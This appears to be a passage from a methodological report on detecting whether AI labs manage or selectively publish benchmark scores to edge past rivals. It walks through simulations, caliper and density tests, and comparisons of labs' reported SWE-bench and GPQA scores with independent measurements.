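Xu and colleagues estimated how much luck inflates the top scores on real leaderboards. For SWE-bench Verified, they drew 268 tasks at random from the 500, allowing repeats, and ranked 173 entries on that sample. They did this 5,000 times and measured how far each winner's score exceeded its score on the full benchmark. After scaling the result to 500 tasks, they estimated that the two tied leaders' 79.2% was about 0.9 points too high. Seven of the 13 rises in the top score during 2025 were smaller than that.

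They also checked the method on 14 benchmarks by ranking models on half of the tasks and rescoring them on the other half. The top model's score was off by an average of 2.4 points before the correction and 0.7 after it. Using half of the tasks exaggerates the problem, but two full-length benchmarks had only 50 tasks, and their estimated inflation was 3.1 and 3.9 points.

These corrections would be too large for most launch tables, because a lab launching one model may not have been especially lucky, unlike the leader of a public leaderboard, which is the luckiest of many entries. They become more relevant if the lab chose among variants or published only its wins.

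### A simulation

A short program can show how different publication rules affect the margins. This one uses the same spread of true margins and the same luck as the worked example.

1. Draw a true ability for the lab's model and another for its rival, each from a bell curve with mean 75 and standard deviation 2.12.
2. Add luck to each, drawn from a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation 1.41. These are the observed scores.
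3. Subtract the rival's score from the lab's to get the margin.
4. Apply a publication rule, such as publishing every lead but only half of the deficits, chosen at random.
5. Record the published margin. Then draw new luck for the same two abilities and record the retest margin.
6. Repeat 100,000 times and count the published margins within a point of zero on each side.

The table shows the results to expect. Narrow means within one point of zero, and the narrow leads average about 0.5 points when published.

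| Rule | Narrow leads per narrow deficit | Average published margin | Average on retest | Narrow leads on retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish everything | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.34 |
| Publish everything, new models 2 points better | 1.2 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.97 |
| Withhold half of all deficits | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.34 |
| Withhold half of narrow deficits | 2.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.34 |
| Withhold every deficit | No deficits | 2.9 | 2.0 | 0.34 |
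| Raise a third of narrow deficits by a point | 2.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.17 |

Three of the rules give a ratio of exactly 2 to 1, so a researcher can't tell from the ratio whether labs withheld results or raised scores. The retests differ, because some of the narrow leads under the last rule were really deficits. But the difference is only 0.17 points, too small to detect with a few dozen models.

In the second row, where new models are usually 2 points better, a lead of half a point is more likely to reflect bad luck than good, so it tends to grow on a retest. A researcher who expects every narrow lead to shrink would be using the wrong baseline.

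A different version of the program simulates launch timing. Suppose a model starts well behind a rival whose score stays fixed, and gains half a point a week. The lab tests it weekly on the same questions, with scores varying randomly by 1.2 points between runs, and launches it the first time it leads. Every published margin is then positive, averaging about 0.9 points. On a retest, the model trails by about 0.4 points on average, because the weekly tests gave it several chances to get lucky. The lab has reported each score accurately, but its rule for choosing the launch date makes the score misleading. This is an extreme case, since real launches need more preparation. Averaging several runs before deciding would also reduce the effect.

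### When labs both withhold and adjust

The effects of withholding results and adjusting scores can partly cancel out. In *Does p-Hacking Mitigate or Exacerbate the Effects of Publication Bias?*, Cai, Pernoud and Xu (2026) studied a similar problem in academic journals, which prefer statistically significant results. P-hacking means adjusting an analysis until it produces such a result.

Cai and colleagues model a researcher who starts with one honest estimate. In fast p-hacking, the researcher pays to repeat the study and get a fresh estimate. In slow p-hacking, the researcher nudges the estimate they already have, and each nudge costs more than the last. A journal publishes every result above a threshold and a fixed fraction of those below it. If the fraction is a half, this is the same as withholding half of the deficits.

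The researcher nudges a result only if it is already close to the threshold, and moves it exactly onto the threshold, which produces a pile-up there. Repeating the study needn't produce a pile-up, because a fresh estimate can land anywhere above the threshold. For a lab, making small changes to a prompt resembles nudging, while trying very different model variants is closer to repeating the study. Labs that rely on variants could therefore manage their scores heavily and leave little clustering at zero. Rerunning a benchmark falls between the two, since chance often changes the score by only a point or so from one run to the next.

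Cai and colleagues proved that nudging makes published results more exaggerated on average when journals are only slightly selective, but less exaggerated when they are very selective. The simulated margins follow the same pattern. Suppose a lab raises every deficit of under a point to exactly zero and publishes the result. If it also publishes everything else, the average margin rises from zero to 0.05 points. If it withholds all other deficits, the average falls from 2.9 points to 2.4, because the raised scores add many margins of zero to a record of larger ones. A lower average lead therefore doesn't necessarily mean more honest reporting.

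Cai and colleagues found signs of both effects in real research. In studies of "nudges", which are small changes in how people are offered a choice, they estimated that p-hacking offset 54% of the bias from selective publication. In studies of whether foreign aid raises economic growth, they estimated that p-hacking increased that bias by 27%. They call this evidence suggestive, and the estimates depend on assumptions about how true effects are distributed.

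Their model also treats the journal's rule as fixed, whereas a lab decides both how to measure a score and whether to publish it. The lab can therefore adjust the measurement or leave out the score, whichever is easier. If it can leave out a row without consequence, it has little reason to spend a week adjusting a harness.

### What each explanation predicts

Several causes can produce the same jump, so a researcher also needs evidence other than the margins. The table lists what to look for.

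| Explanation | Margins | Independent scores | Missing results | Page revisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No management | Smooth through zero, perhaps with more leads than deficits | Differences from labs' scores unrelated to the threshold | Unrelated to whether the lab led | Corrections in both directions |
| Score raised | Too few narrow deficits and too many narrow leads | Lower than reported, especially for narrow leads | No particular pattern | Later corrections mostly lower the lab's score |
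| Result withheld | Too few narrow deficits, with no surplus of narrow leads | Published scores mostly hold up | Mostly benchmarks where the lab trailed | Unfavourable rows disappear |
| Launch timed | Too few deficits on the benchmark that decided the date | Slightly lower than reported on that benchmark | Whole models, not single rows | No particular pattern |
| Rival's figure chosen | A jump in launch tables that fades against the best public score | Lab's score holds up, but the rival's is higher than shown | The strongest rival or its best version | The rival or its score changes |

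Training towards the test is an exception to the second row, because retesting on the same questions won't reveal it. A lab may leave out a benchmark because it is faulty, expensive or too easy, so an omission is suspicious only if the lab drops such benchmarks more often when it trails. Similarly, a single correction that lowers a score, like OpenAI's for GPT-5 on SWE-bench Verified, is what an honest lab would publish after finding a mistake.

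## Testing for a jump at the rival's score

The simplest tests for a jump at zero need only a few counts, while more elaborate ones estimate the shape of the distribution near zero. All of them compare the margins labs published with those expected from honest reporting, so each relies on an assumption about how honest margins would be distributed.

The examples below use one invented data set of 200 margins, which doesn't describe any real lab. Its tallest bin is just above zero.

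| Margin in points | −2 to −1 | −1 to 0 | 0 to +1 | +1 to +2 | Further from zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of margins | 18 | 12 | 30 | 24 | 116 |

### Comparing a bin with its neighbours

Burgstahler and Dichev's test, the standardised difference, assumes that an honest count in any bin would be about the average of the counts on either side. The researcher subtracts that average from the actual count and divides by the amount that luck would typically move the difference:

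*z* = (*n* − *m*) / √( *Np*(1 − *p*) + *Nq*(1 − *q*)/4 )

Here *n* is the count in the bin, *m* is the average count in the two neighbouring bins, and *N* is the total number of margins. The bin holds a share *p* of all margins, and the two neighbouring bins together hold a share *q*. By chance alone, the test statistic falls above 1.96 or below −1.96 about 5% of the time.

The bin just below zero has 12 margins and its neighbours average 24, which gives

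(12 − 24) / √(11.28 + 9.12) ≈ −2.7

The bin just above zero has 30 and its neighbours average 18, which gives

(30 − 18) / √(25.5 + 7.38) ≈ +2.1

Both values are beyond 1.96, but the formula slightly overstates them because it leaves out a term, as Lahr (2014) points out in *An improved test for earnings management using kernel density estimation*. A margin that falls in one bin can't also fall in the next, so the counts aren't independent. Adding the missing term, *Npq*, under the square root changes the results to −2.5 and +1.9, and the second is no longer significant.

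The two results are also not independent, because each bin counts as a neighbour in the other's test. Suppose that, without manipulation, the two bins below zero and the two above would hold 18, 20, 22 and 24 results, but labs withheld eight narrow deficits. The bin just above zero would still hold 22, but its neighbours would average 18, so it would appear to have four too many.

The test is also harder to interpret here because the tallest bin is the one just above the threshold. The peak of any distribution is higher than the average of its neighbours, so Burgstahler and Chuk treat a significant result there as inconclusive. Labs' margins may well peak close to zero even without score management, since the leading models often have similar scores. If so, the shortage below zero is better evidence of score management than the surplus above it.

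### Counting leads and deficits

The caliper test uses only the results in a narrow band around the threshold. Gerber and Malhotra introduced it in 2008 to look for bias in published research. It assumes that, without bias, results just above and just below the threshold would be about equally common, according to Replicability Index's *Publication Bias*.

Of the 42 margins within a point of zero in the invented data, 30 are leads. If leads and deficits were equally likely, like heads and tails in a coin toss, a split at least this uneven in either direction would occur about 0.8% of the time.

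An even split may be the wrong baseline. *The Power of Tests for Detecting p-Hacking* (Elliott, Kudrin and Wüthrich, 2022) leaves caliper tests out of its comparison because they give too many false alarms when honest results also bunch above a threshold. The earlier simulation, in which new models were 2 points better on average, gave a baseline of 1.2 to 1. With that baseline, the chance of a split as uneven as 30 to 12 is about 4%, compared with 0.8% for an even split.

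### How many narrow margins a test needs

A test's power is its chance of detecting a real effect. Researchers often aim for 80% power while accepting a 5% chance of a false alarm. For a caliper test, the number of margins needed inside the band is about

*n* = [ (1.96√(*a*(1 − *a*)) + 0.84√(*b*(1 − *b*))) / (*b* − *a*) ]²

where *a* is the share of leads under honest reporting and *b* is the share the researcher wants to be able to detect. To tell a 2 to 1 split from an even one, *a* is 1/2, *b* is 2/3 and *n* is about 68. The invented data set has only 42 narrow margins, so it would detect a true 2 to 1 split only slightly more than half the time.

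Margins from the same launch may lean the same way, which reduces the information in each. If a lab tests its model with an unusually good harness, several rows of the launch table may move from narrow deficits to narrow leads together. A standard correction multiplies the required number by

1 + (*k* − 1)*r*

where *k* is the number of narrow margins per launch and *r* is the correlation between them. With three per launch and a correlation of 0.3, both chosen for illustration, the multiplier is 1.6.

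| Split to detect | Honest split is even | Honest split is 1.2 to 1 | Honest split is even, margins correlated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 1 | 68 | 128 | 109 |
| 1.5 to 1 | 194 | About 650 | 310 |

About a quarter of the pilot's 23 margins were narrow leads or deficits. At that rate, finding 68 narrow margins would require about 260 margins in total, and finding 194 would require about 740. The smaller data set looks feasible, since Baack and colleagues listed 112 releases in 2025 that featured a benchmark, though each release would have to supply more than two usable margins on average. The larger one would probably take several years of launches.

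The same correlation also weakens a result that looks significant. If the invented margins were correlated like this, the chance of a 30 to 12 split would again be about 4% instead of 0.8%. A researcher who doesn't know the correlation can randomly choose, for each launch, whether to flip the signs of all its margins, turning leads into deficits and deficits into leads. Repeating this thousands of times shows how often luck produces a split at least as uneven as the real one.

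This is a kind of permutation test. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) used a different permutation test to compare models' estimated abilities on benchmarks that labs had optimised for with their estimated abilities on other benchmarks. It found no statistically significant sign of optimisation or strategic reporting, but it didn't test for a jump at rivals' scores.

One rival's score can be the threshold for several launches, and flipping signs by launch doesn't account for this. The researcher should also drop each rival score in turn and check that the result doesn't depend on any single one.

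### The caliper test on the pilot margins

The pilot has three narrow leads, three narrow deficits and a tie. Without the tie, half of the six results are leads, as expected under an even split. Widening the band to three points adds one lead and one deficit, so the split stays even.

Three leads out of six is very weak evidence of honest reporting, because it is compatible with a true share of leads anywhere from 12% to 88%. With six results, only a 6 to 0 split would be significant at the 5% level. If labs published two narrow leads for every narrow deficit on average, the test would detect the imbalance only about 9% of the time.

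Six of the seven margins also belong to OpenAI's models, so the result is weak evidence about other labs. The seventh, Gemini 3 Pro's −1.0 on SWE-bench Verified, is on the edge of the band. Excluding the edges would leave three leads, two deficits and the tie.

Research on other subjects has run into the same shortage of results near the threshold. *Publication bias and p-hacking in the effect of COVID-19 on learning* (2026) ran caliper tests with several bands and thresholds and found little consistent evidence of bunching. But only three results fell in the standard band around the main threshold. Even all three falling on the same side would have been weak evidence of bunching, because that would happen by chance a quarter of the time.

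### Estimating the height on each side

A density test estimates how closely packed the margins are just below and just above zero. Unlike the caliper test, it allows for a distribution that is already rising or falling near zero.

McCrary (2007), in *Manipulation of the Running Variable in the Regression Discontinuity Design*, does this in two steps. The researcher first makes a histogram with very narrow bins, none of which crosses the threshold. The second step fits a line to the bins on each side separately, giving most weight to those nearest the threshold, and extends both lines to zero. If the heights there are *f*₋ and *f*₊, the size of the jump and its standard error are

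*θ* = ln *f*₊ − ln *f*₋

√( (24/5)(1/*f*₊ + 1/*f*₋) / (*Nh*) )

The bandwidth *h* is how far from zero the fit extends on each side.

A crude version of the test is possible by hand, using the invented data and a bandwidth of 2 points. Below zero, the counts fall from 18 to 12 as margins approach the threshold, so a line through them reaches 9 there. Above zero, the counts fall from 30 to 24 as margins grow, so a line extended back to the threshold reaches 33. The jump is ln(33/9) ≈ 1.30 with a standard error of 0.58, or about 2.2 standard errors from zero. The height just above the threshold is probably between 1.2 and 11.5 times the height just below it, a very wide range.

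A proper version of this test needs much narrower bins and more data. McCrary recommends a bandwidth more than ten times the bin width, and the smallest samples in his simulations had 1,000 observations. At that size, the test gave false alarms about 4% to 7% of the time, close to the intended 5%.

McCrary applied the test to elections to the US House of Representatives from 1900 to 1990 and found no jump at the point where the Democratic candidate wins. He did find strong evidence of a jump in votes on bills within the House. Members can trade votes, and the House is most likely to vote on bills that are expected to pass narrowly. So a jump can appear even when every vote is counted correctly, and release selection could similarly produce one from accurate benchmark scores.

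In *Simple Local Polynomial Density Estimators*, Cattaneo, Jansson and Ma (2018) measure how steeply the share of results at or below a value rises as that value increases. In the invented data, the share rises by 6 percentage points between −1 and 0 and by 15 between 0 and +1. Their test compares the slopes on the two sides of the threshold. It doesn't use a histogram, so the researcher has to choose a bandwidth but not a bin width.

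They tried the test on Head Start, a US programme for young children that helped the 300 poorest counties apply for funding. The government had ranked counties using older census data, so no county could have adjusted its position, and the test found no jump. One version of the test used 537 counties near the cutoff, while McCrary's method reduced the data to 48 bins. Using individual results rather than bins should help when the data set is small.

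*Manipulation testing based on density discontinuity* (2018), by the same researchers, describes a more powerful version of the test, which assumes that the distribution has the same slope and curvature on both sides of the threshold. It also cites a test by Frandsen for data that can take only certain values, which may suit benchmark scores better.

### Estimating how many results moved

A bunching estimate measures how many results are missing below the threshold and how many extra results are above it. The researcher leaves out the bins nearest the threshold, fits a smooth curve to the rest, and uses the curve to predict the counts in the omitted bins.

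de la Rosa and Niebuhr (2019), in *Loss aversion and the zero-earnings discontinuity*, applied this to 189,598 quarterly earnings reports. They found about 2,579 fewer small losses than the curve predicted and 2,202 more small profits. One explanation they suggest for the difference is that some firms with small losses gave up on reaching zero and reported larger losses instead.

For the invented data, a straight line from 18 to 24 predicts 20 margins just below zero and 22 just above. The actual counts are 12 and 30, eight fewer than predicted below zero and eight more above. The surplus above zero fits raised scores better than withheld results.

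But the estimates are too imprecise to tell these explanations apart. If each count varies by chance by about its square root, the standard error is 4.8 for the shortage and 6.5 for the surplus. Chance could easily produce a surplus of eight even if the true surplus were zero.

A likelihood-based test uses a similar curve but builds the management into a model. Suppose that, without management, the 42 narrow margins would include 20 deficits and 22 leads, and that labs raise a share *a* of the deficits. The expected share of leads is then

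(22 + 20*a*) / 42

which matches the observed 30 out of 42 when *a* is 0.4. The observed split is about 24 times as probable with that value as with no management, and luck would produce so large a ratio about 1% of the time. That figure is too confident, because it treats the predicted 20 and 22 as known, when they come from just 42 other margins.

Basu and Byzalov (2017), in *Modeling Earnings Discontinuities*, developed a much fuller model of this kind for company earnings. They report large improvements over histogram tests and say their method changes some major findings. Researchers can also use it to examine what makes earnings management more likely. With data on enough launches, a researcher could let *a* depend on how many rivals had launched recently, or on whether the lab was about to sell shares.

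### Which practices leave a jump

Some kinds of score management would escape all of these tests. Elliott and colleagues simulated researchers who try several versions of an analysis to get a statistically significant result. Some stop at the first significant result, while others try every version and report the best.

The table gives the density test's detection rate in one of their set-ups, which starts with 5,000 results and has half of the researchers searching. In the last column, journals publish every significant result but only a tenth of the others.

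| How researchers search | Everything published | Selective publication |
|---|---|---|
| Stop once the result is significant | 26% | 99.7% |
| Try everything and report the best | 5% | 95% |

The 5% detection rate is no higher than the false-alarm rate, so a lab that always reports its best run would probably escape detection, even if it raises its scores more than a lab that stops as soon as it passes a rival.

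Selective publication was much easier to detect than searching. So if a few hundred margins showed a clear jump, selective publication would be a more likely cause than labs adjusting individual scores. *Evaluating Public Supports to the Investment Activities of Business Firms* (2020) used a density test to find a jump in published estimates, and similarly warns that the jump isn't proof of p-hacking.

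### Choices that create or hide a jump

A bin edge must fall at the threshold, because moving the bins can erase the jump in the invented data. If the margins are evenly spread within each bin and the researcher shifts every bin by half a point, so that one runs from −0.5 to +0.5, the three bins around zero hold 15, 21 and 27. The middle count is the average of its neighbours, so the standardised difference is zero.

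The choice of bin width can also change the result. Degiannakis, Giannopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *An alternative approach to detect earnings management to meet or beat benchmarks*, found that studies of earnings had used widths from 0.0025 to 0.01 on the same scale. Lahr's procedure reduces smoothing until the fitted curve is consistent with the data as a whole, then tests for a jump. It found no jump at zero earnings in any year after 2003, whereas Burgstahler and Dichev's test still found one in most years. In the invented data, widening the caliper band to two points doubles the number of margins to 84 but lowers the share of leads from 71% to 64%.

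Counting ties as leads can change the result. If eight of the 30 margins just above zero were exact ties, excluding them would leave 22 leads out of 34, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 12% of the time. The main test should therefore exclude ties. But a lab that only wants to match its rival would produce extra ties, so an unusually large number of them needs a separate explanation.

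Coarse scores also limit which benchmarks are usable. On a 500-task benchmark, scores move in steps of 0.2 points, so a lab can lead or trail its rival by five different margins of a point or less. On a 30-question test, each step is 3.3 points, so the only margin that small is a tie. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (2026) describes an AI contest with 11 public scenarios, worth about 9.1 points each. Four teams tied for the highest planning score, 72.73. Benchmarks this short can't contribute to a test of one-point margins unless labs average many runs.

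Rounding can also move a margin across the edge of a band. On GPQA Diamond, a lead of two questions is 1.01 points. If the models answer 171 and 169 questions correctly, their published scores are 86.4% and 85.4%, and the lead appears to be 1.0. If they answer 170 and 168, the scores are 85.9% and 84.8%, and the lead appears to be 1.1. Only the first lead would count as within a point. Where labs publish enough detail, the researcher should use the number of correct answers.

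Lahr found that rounding could explain the apparent jump in how often firms beat analysts' forecasts. Small differences round to zero, which creates a spike there and leaves gaps on either side. When he added a random amount of up to half a cent in either direction to each forecast error, the jump disappeared. The same fix would be reasonable for benchmark scores rounded to a tenth of a point. For a 30-question test, the random amounts would have to be large enough to hide any real jump.

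The most serious problem is choosing the threshold after seeing the margins, because the researcher can then pick whichever one gives the result they want. Someone who tests five unrelated thresholds at the 5% level and reports the most striking result has about a 23% chance of a false alarm. Choosing between GPT-5's launch score and its later score after seeing the margins would have a similar effect.

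### False thresholds and independent scores

A researcher should run the same test at false thresholds, which are values no lab has a reason to aim for. If a similar jump appears at margins of −6 or +7, the jump at zero probably comes from rounding or from an uneven mix of benchmarks. If the researcher tests 20 false thresholds and the jump at zero is larger than the jump at any of them, the chance of that happening by luck is about 1 in 21.

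False thresholds must be far enough from the real one that they don't share its bins. A false threshold at −1 in the invented data has 18 margins just below it and 12 just above, but those 12 are the same narrow deficits whose shortage the main test detected.

It can also be hard to find a value that nobody cares about. De la Rosa and Niebuhr found weak signs of extra results in a small range around 2% of assets, and suggested that firms might be trying to reach targets other than zero. Round numbers are risky choices, as the jumps in earnings per share showed. If labs like to report scores of at least 90%, 90% is a real threshold.

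An obsolete model's score, as long as some new models still score close to it, is a better false threshold than a rival score published a few weeks after the launch. The lab couldn't have known the later score, but the rival may have been trying to beat the lab's score, which would produce a jump in the opposite direction.

Running the test again on independent scores helps show where a jump comes from. Degiannakis and colleagues describe a similar comparison by Donelson and others, who studied firms that faced lawsuits and later corrected their earnings. The jump in the original figures was absent from the corrected ones. If a jump appeared in labs' reported margins but not in independent margins for the same pairs of models, the labs' measurement choices might be responsible. A jump in both would point to selective disclosure, launch timing or training towards the test.

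Independent scores are new measurements, and the noise they add can smooth away a jump, as it did with company earnings. If noise typically shifts a margin by 2 points on a retest, a model that is really half a point ahead will trail about 40% of the time. The researcher can check for this as Dechow and colleagues did, by adding random errors of the same size to the reported figures. If that also removes the jump, we can learn very little from its absence in the independent scores.

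### Writing the plan first

Before collecting the margins, the researcher should publish a dated plan that lists the benchmarks, the rule for choosing the rival, the width of the band, the treatment of ties, the split expected under honest reporting, and the false thresholds. The plan should also state how many narrow margins to collect before running the test. Otherwise the researcher could run the test after every launch and stop when the result became significant.

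A reasonable main test would be a caliper test on margins of up to one point, excluding ties, with both an even split and a 1.2 to 1 split as baselines. It should use benchmarks with at least a few hundred tasks and keep each launch's margins together when estimating the role of luck. A density test could check the result once there are enough margins. Because the pilot influenced these choices, the test should use only launches later than those in the pilot.

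## Comparing reported scores with independent measurements

If labs inflate their scores, their reported scores should be higher on average than independent ones. If they do it specifically to pass rivals, the gap should be larger for models that narrowly lead than for models that narrowly trail.

The average gap is easier to measure, but it can appear even if every lab is honest. If an outside tester's harness lowers every model's score by 3 points, the average gap will be 3 points. The gap should still be nearly the same for models that narrowly lead and models that narrowly trail. Leading models are slightly more likely to have had lucky reported scores, but in the earlier simulation this adds only about 0.15 points to the difference between the two groups.

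Few scores have a second measurement. *The novelty exposed* (2026), a review of 40 technical reports on open models, found that only eight included any third-party evaluation. *Evaluation Cards* found 181 cases where more than one organisation had measured the same thing, and the scores differed by more than 5% in 94 of them. These counts don't show which organisations' scores were higher.

### Eight models on GPQA Diamond

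Epoch AI compared its own GPQA Diamond scores with published ones for eight models, one from each developer.

| Model | Reported | Epoch AI | Gap | Epoch AI's standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 | 2.6 |
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 | 3.2 |
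| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 | 2.7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 | 2.8 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 | 2.7 |

Epoch AI divided each gap by the standard error of its own score. The largest result was 1.0, below the 1.96 threshold for significance. Epoch AI concluded that most developers' scores align closely with its own and that systematic overestimation is rare.

With a standard error of 2.7 points, the tests flag a lab's score only if it is at least 5.3 points too high. If every lab had added a point or two, all of them would probably have passed.

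Pooling the models helps. Mistral hadn't published a GPQA score, so Epoch AI used a third party's figure that the company endorsed. The other seven scores are the labs' own. They average 1.1 points above Epoch AI's, and six of the seven are higher. Adding up the seven test statistics and dividing by √7 gives

3.03 / 2.65 ≈ 1.1

Luck alone would produce a value at least this far from zero about 25% of the time, so the pooled gap isn't significant either.

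However, the standard errors are too large for this comparison. They include variation from the choice of questions, which cancels out here because both sides used the same 198 questions. The remaining error is mostly randomness in the model's answers, which shrinks as a tester averages more runs.

The gaps themselves suggest how much error is left. If Epoch AI's standard errors were right for this purpose, the seven gaps should vary by about 2.7 points around their average. They vary by only 1.0, which would happen by chance about 1% of the time. A rough calculation also gives an error of about a point. The imaginary model in the earlier example varied by 1.6 points from run to run. Epoch AI writes that testers usually average 8 to 32 runs on a benchmark like GPQA. If Epoch AI averaged 16 runs and the lab averaged four, the typical error in the gap would be

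√( 1.6²/16 + 1.6²/4 ) ≈ 0.9 points

Using the observed variation instead of the published standard errors, the average gap is about three times its own standard error:

1.14 / (1.0/√7) ≈ 3.0

The labs' scores seem to be slightly higher than Epoch AI's, by about two questions out of 198 on average. The plausible range for the average gap is 0.2 to 2.1 points. With seven models, a result this extreme would occur by chance about 2% of the time if there were no real difference.

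That is weak evidence of inflation because it comes from only seven models and from a reanalysis chosen after seeing the results. Epoch AI also warns that its method can't detect a bias in its own testing, and a slightly worse prompt could lower every model's score by a point.

The eight models rank in the same order on Epoch AI's scores as on the published ones, so any inflation did not change the ranking. Grok 4's lead over Gemini 2.5 Pro grew from 1.1 points in the published scores to 2.2 in Epoch AI's.

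The comparison is getting old, too. It covers models released between 2023 and 2025, and Epoch AI now describes GPQA as "clearly saturated".

### Twelve models on SWE-bench Verified

The gaps are much larger on SWE-bench Verified. The next table compares labs' reported scores with those from Vals AI, which tests nearly every model with the same simple harness that gives the model only a command line. The reported scores come from the pilot and from a list of labs' own results kept by There's An AI For That, a directory of AI tools. Some rows may compare slightly different versions or effort settings of a model.

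| Model | Reported | Vals AI | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.8 | 54.4 | +9.4 |
| GPT-5 | 74.9 | 69.0 | +5.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.2 | 70.0 | +7.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 76.3 | 69.8 | +6.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.2 | 76.4 | −0.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.9 | 76.4 | +4.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 80.0 | 75.8 | +4.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.8 | 78.2 | +2.6 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 80.2 | 74.2 | +6.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.6 | 78.8 | +1.8 |
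| Claude Opus 4.7 | 87.6 | 82.0 | +5.6 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 80.4 | 68.8 | +11.6 |

The average gap is 5.4 points, close to the 5.0 that SPAR found across 194 pairs of scores. Of the 12 reported scores, 11 are higher than Vals AI's, and the exception is Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 0.2 points higher in the independent test. An OpenAI spokesperson told Forlini that "most evaluations have noise within a few percentage points", but noise should lower reported scores as often as it raises them.

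Other outside testers have also measured lower scores than the labs reported. According to gu-log's blog post *Epoch AI Re-Ran SWE-bench Verified* (2026), Epoch AI measured 68% for GPT-5.1 and 74% for GPT-5.2, each about 2 points below Vals AI's figure. LayerLens' *What a benchmark score actually measures* describes two runs of Qwen 3.7 Max, with the harness Vals AI uses, that scored 70.6% and 72.8%. Vals AI measured 68.8%, and the lab reported 80.4%.

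These testers all used fairly simple harnesses, so their agreement doesn't show that the labs' figures are wrong. Vals AI acknowledges that a better harness may exist for any given model but prefers to treat all models alike. Changing the harness can move GPT-5's score by up to 11 points, so a different harness could easily explain a gap of 5.9 points.

In Vals AI's tests, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 both scored lower in their labs' own coding products than with the simple harness. GPT-5.5 scored 76.4% in OpenAI's Codex, compared with 82.6% with the simple harness, and Opus 4.8 scored 85.8% in Claude Code, compared with 88.6%. The runs in the labs' products cost about half as much per task for GPT-5.5 and a third as much for Opus 4.8, so the models may have done less work. If the harness does explain the labs' higher reported scores, it is probably one they tuned for the benchmark rather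 than the one customers use.

### Mistakes by outside testers

Outside testers' mistakes usually lower a score. When Epoch AI tested hosting companies, it ran into rate limits, empty replies and timeouts, and marked as wrong any question that still failed after three retries. Outsiders may also connect to a model less effectively. OpenAI reports gains of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified from using its newer programming interface, and MiniMax reports a difference of 23 points on tau-bench, a customer-service test.

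An independent score can rise because the tester's methods improve, as happened when Epoch AI upgraded SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. Anyone who had compared labs' scores with Epoch AI's a month earlier would have found larger gaps and might have blamed the labs for them.

Even a careful attempt to reproduce a benchmark score may not use the same questions. *Every Eval Ever* (2026), which proposes a common format for test results, describes an attempt to reproduce published scores for three models on 14 benchmarks. On one benchmark, the official run and the new one followed the same procedure but used different examples, because a data-processing tool had changed the order of the rows.

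GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 show that the choice of harness can account for the entire gap between a reported score and an independent one. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the standard harness lets the model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep, while the more capable one also preserves its earlier reasoning and condenses long conversations. OpenAI's launch post gives the higher score, so the gap is 37 points if the standard harness is the fair one and zero if the more capable harness is. The higher score also cost less to produce, $19,000 instead of $26,000, so OpenAI didn't get it simply by paying for more computation. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, ARC Prize published both scores on launch day.

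Harness differences probably also explain why the gap is small on GPQA, which needs little more than a prompt, and large on SWE-bench. A lab could have inflated its GPQA score by generating many answers to each question and using the most common one, but Epoch AI found no evidence of this. However, labs also have more ways to manage their scores on coding tests, so the same pattern would appear if they were using them.

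### The two versions of o3

Sometimes the outside tester has a different model from the one the lab tested. In December 2024, OpenAI presented o3 and reported a score of just over 25% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of difficult, unpublished mathematics problems. Meyer (2025), in *'Manipulative and disgraceful': OpenAI's critics seize on math benchmarking scandal*, reported that models such as GPT-4 and Gemini had scored less than 2%. After OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, Epoch AI measured its score at around 10%, according to Gülen (2025), in *OpenAI's o3 claimed 25%, independent test says "try 10"*.

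The two scores may come from different sets of problems. BusinessGhana quotes Epoch AI as saying that one version of the benchmark had 180 problems and a later one had 290. But this difference probably can't explain the whole drop. A score of 25% on 180 problems means 45 correct answers. If the larger set included all the earlier problems, those 45 answers would still give o3 a score of 15.5%, even if it failed every new problem.

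ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that OpenAI confirmed the released o3 was a different model from the preview and couldn't use as much computation. When ARC Prize tested both on its first benchmark, ARC-AGI-1, the preview scored 76% at its lower computation setting and 88% at its higher one, while the released model scored 41% at low effort and 53% at medium. OpenAI had included 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset in the preview's training but didn't train the released model on it directly.

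ARC Prize couldn't get a usable score for the released o3 at high effort. The model answered only 37 of 100 tasks and got 82% of them right, which would be a score of about 30% if the unanswered tasks counted as failures. ARC Prize left the result off its leaderboard, partly because the tasks that finish first tend to be easier.

OpenAI's 25% was therefore a misleading guide to the product customers got, but it may well have been accurate for the model OpenAI tested. BusinessGhana reports that OpenAI had also published a lower-bound score in December. OpenAI didn't need 25% to overtake a rival, because the released o3 still scored higher than the models from xAI and Anthropic in the results Crouse lists in *OpenAI's o3*. OpenAI's smaller o4-mini and o3-mini scored higher than o3.

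Epoch AI wasn't fully independent of OpenAI. OpenAI had paid for FrontierMath and could see most of its problems and solutions, though Epoch AI held back a set. OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the problems and solutions. *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* says that Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the arrangement publicly. Epoch AI still published a score less than half the one OpenAI reported.

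### How much a prompt can add

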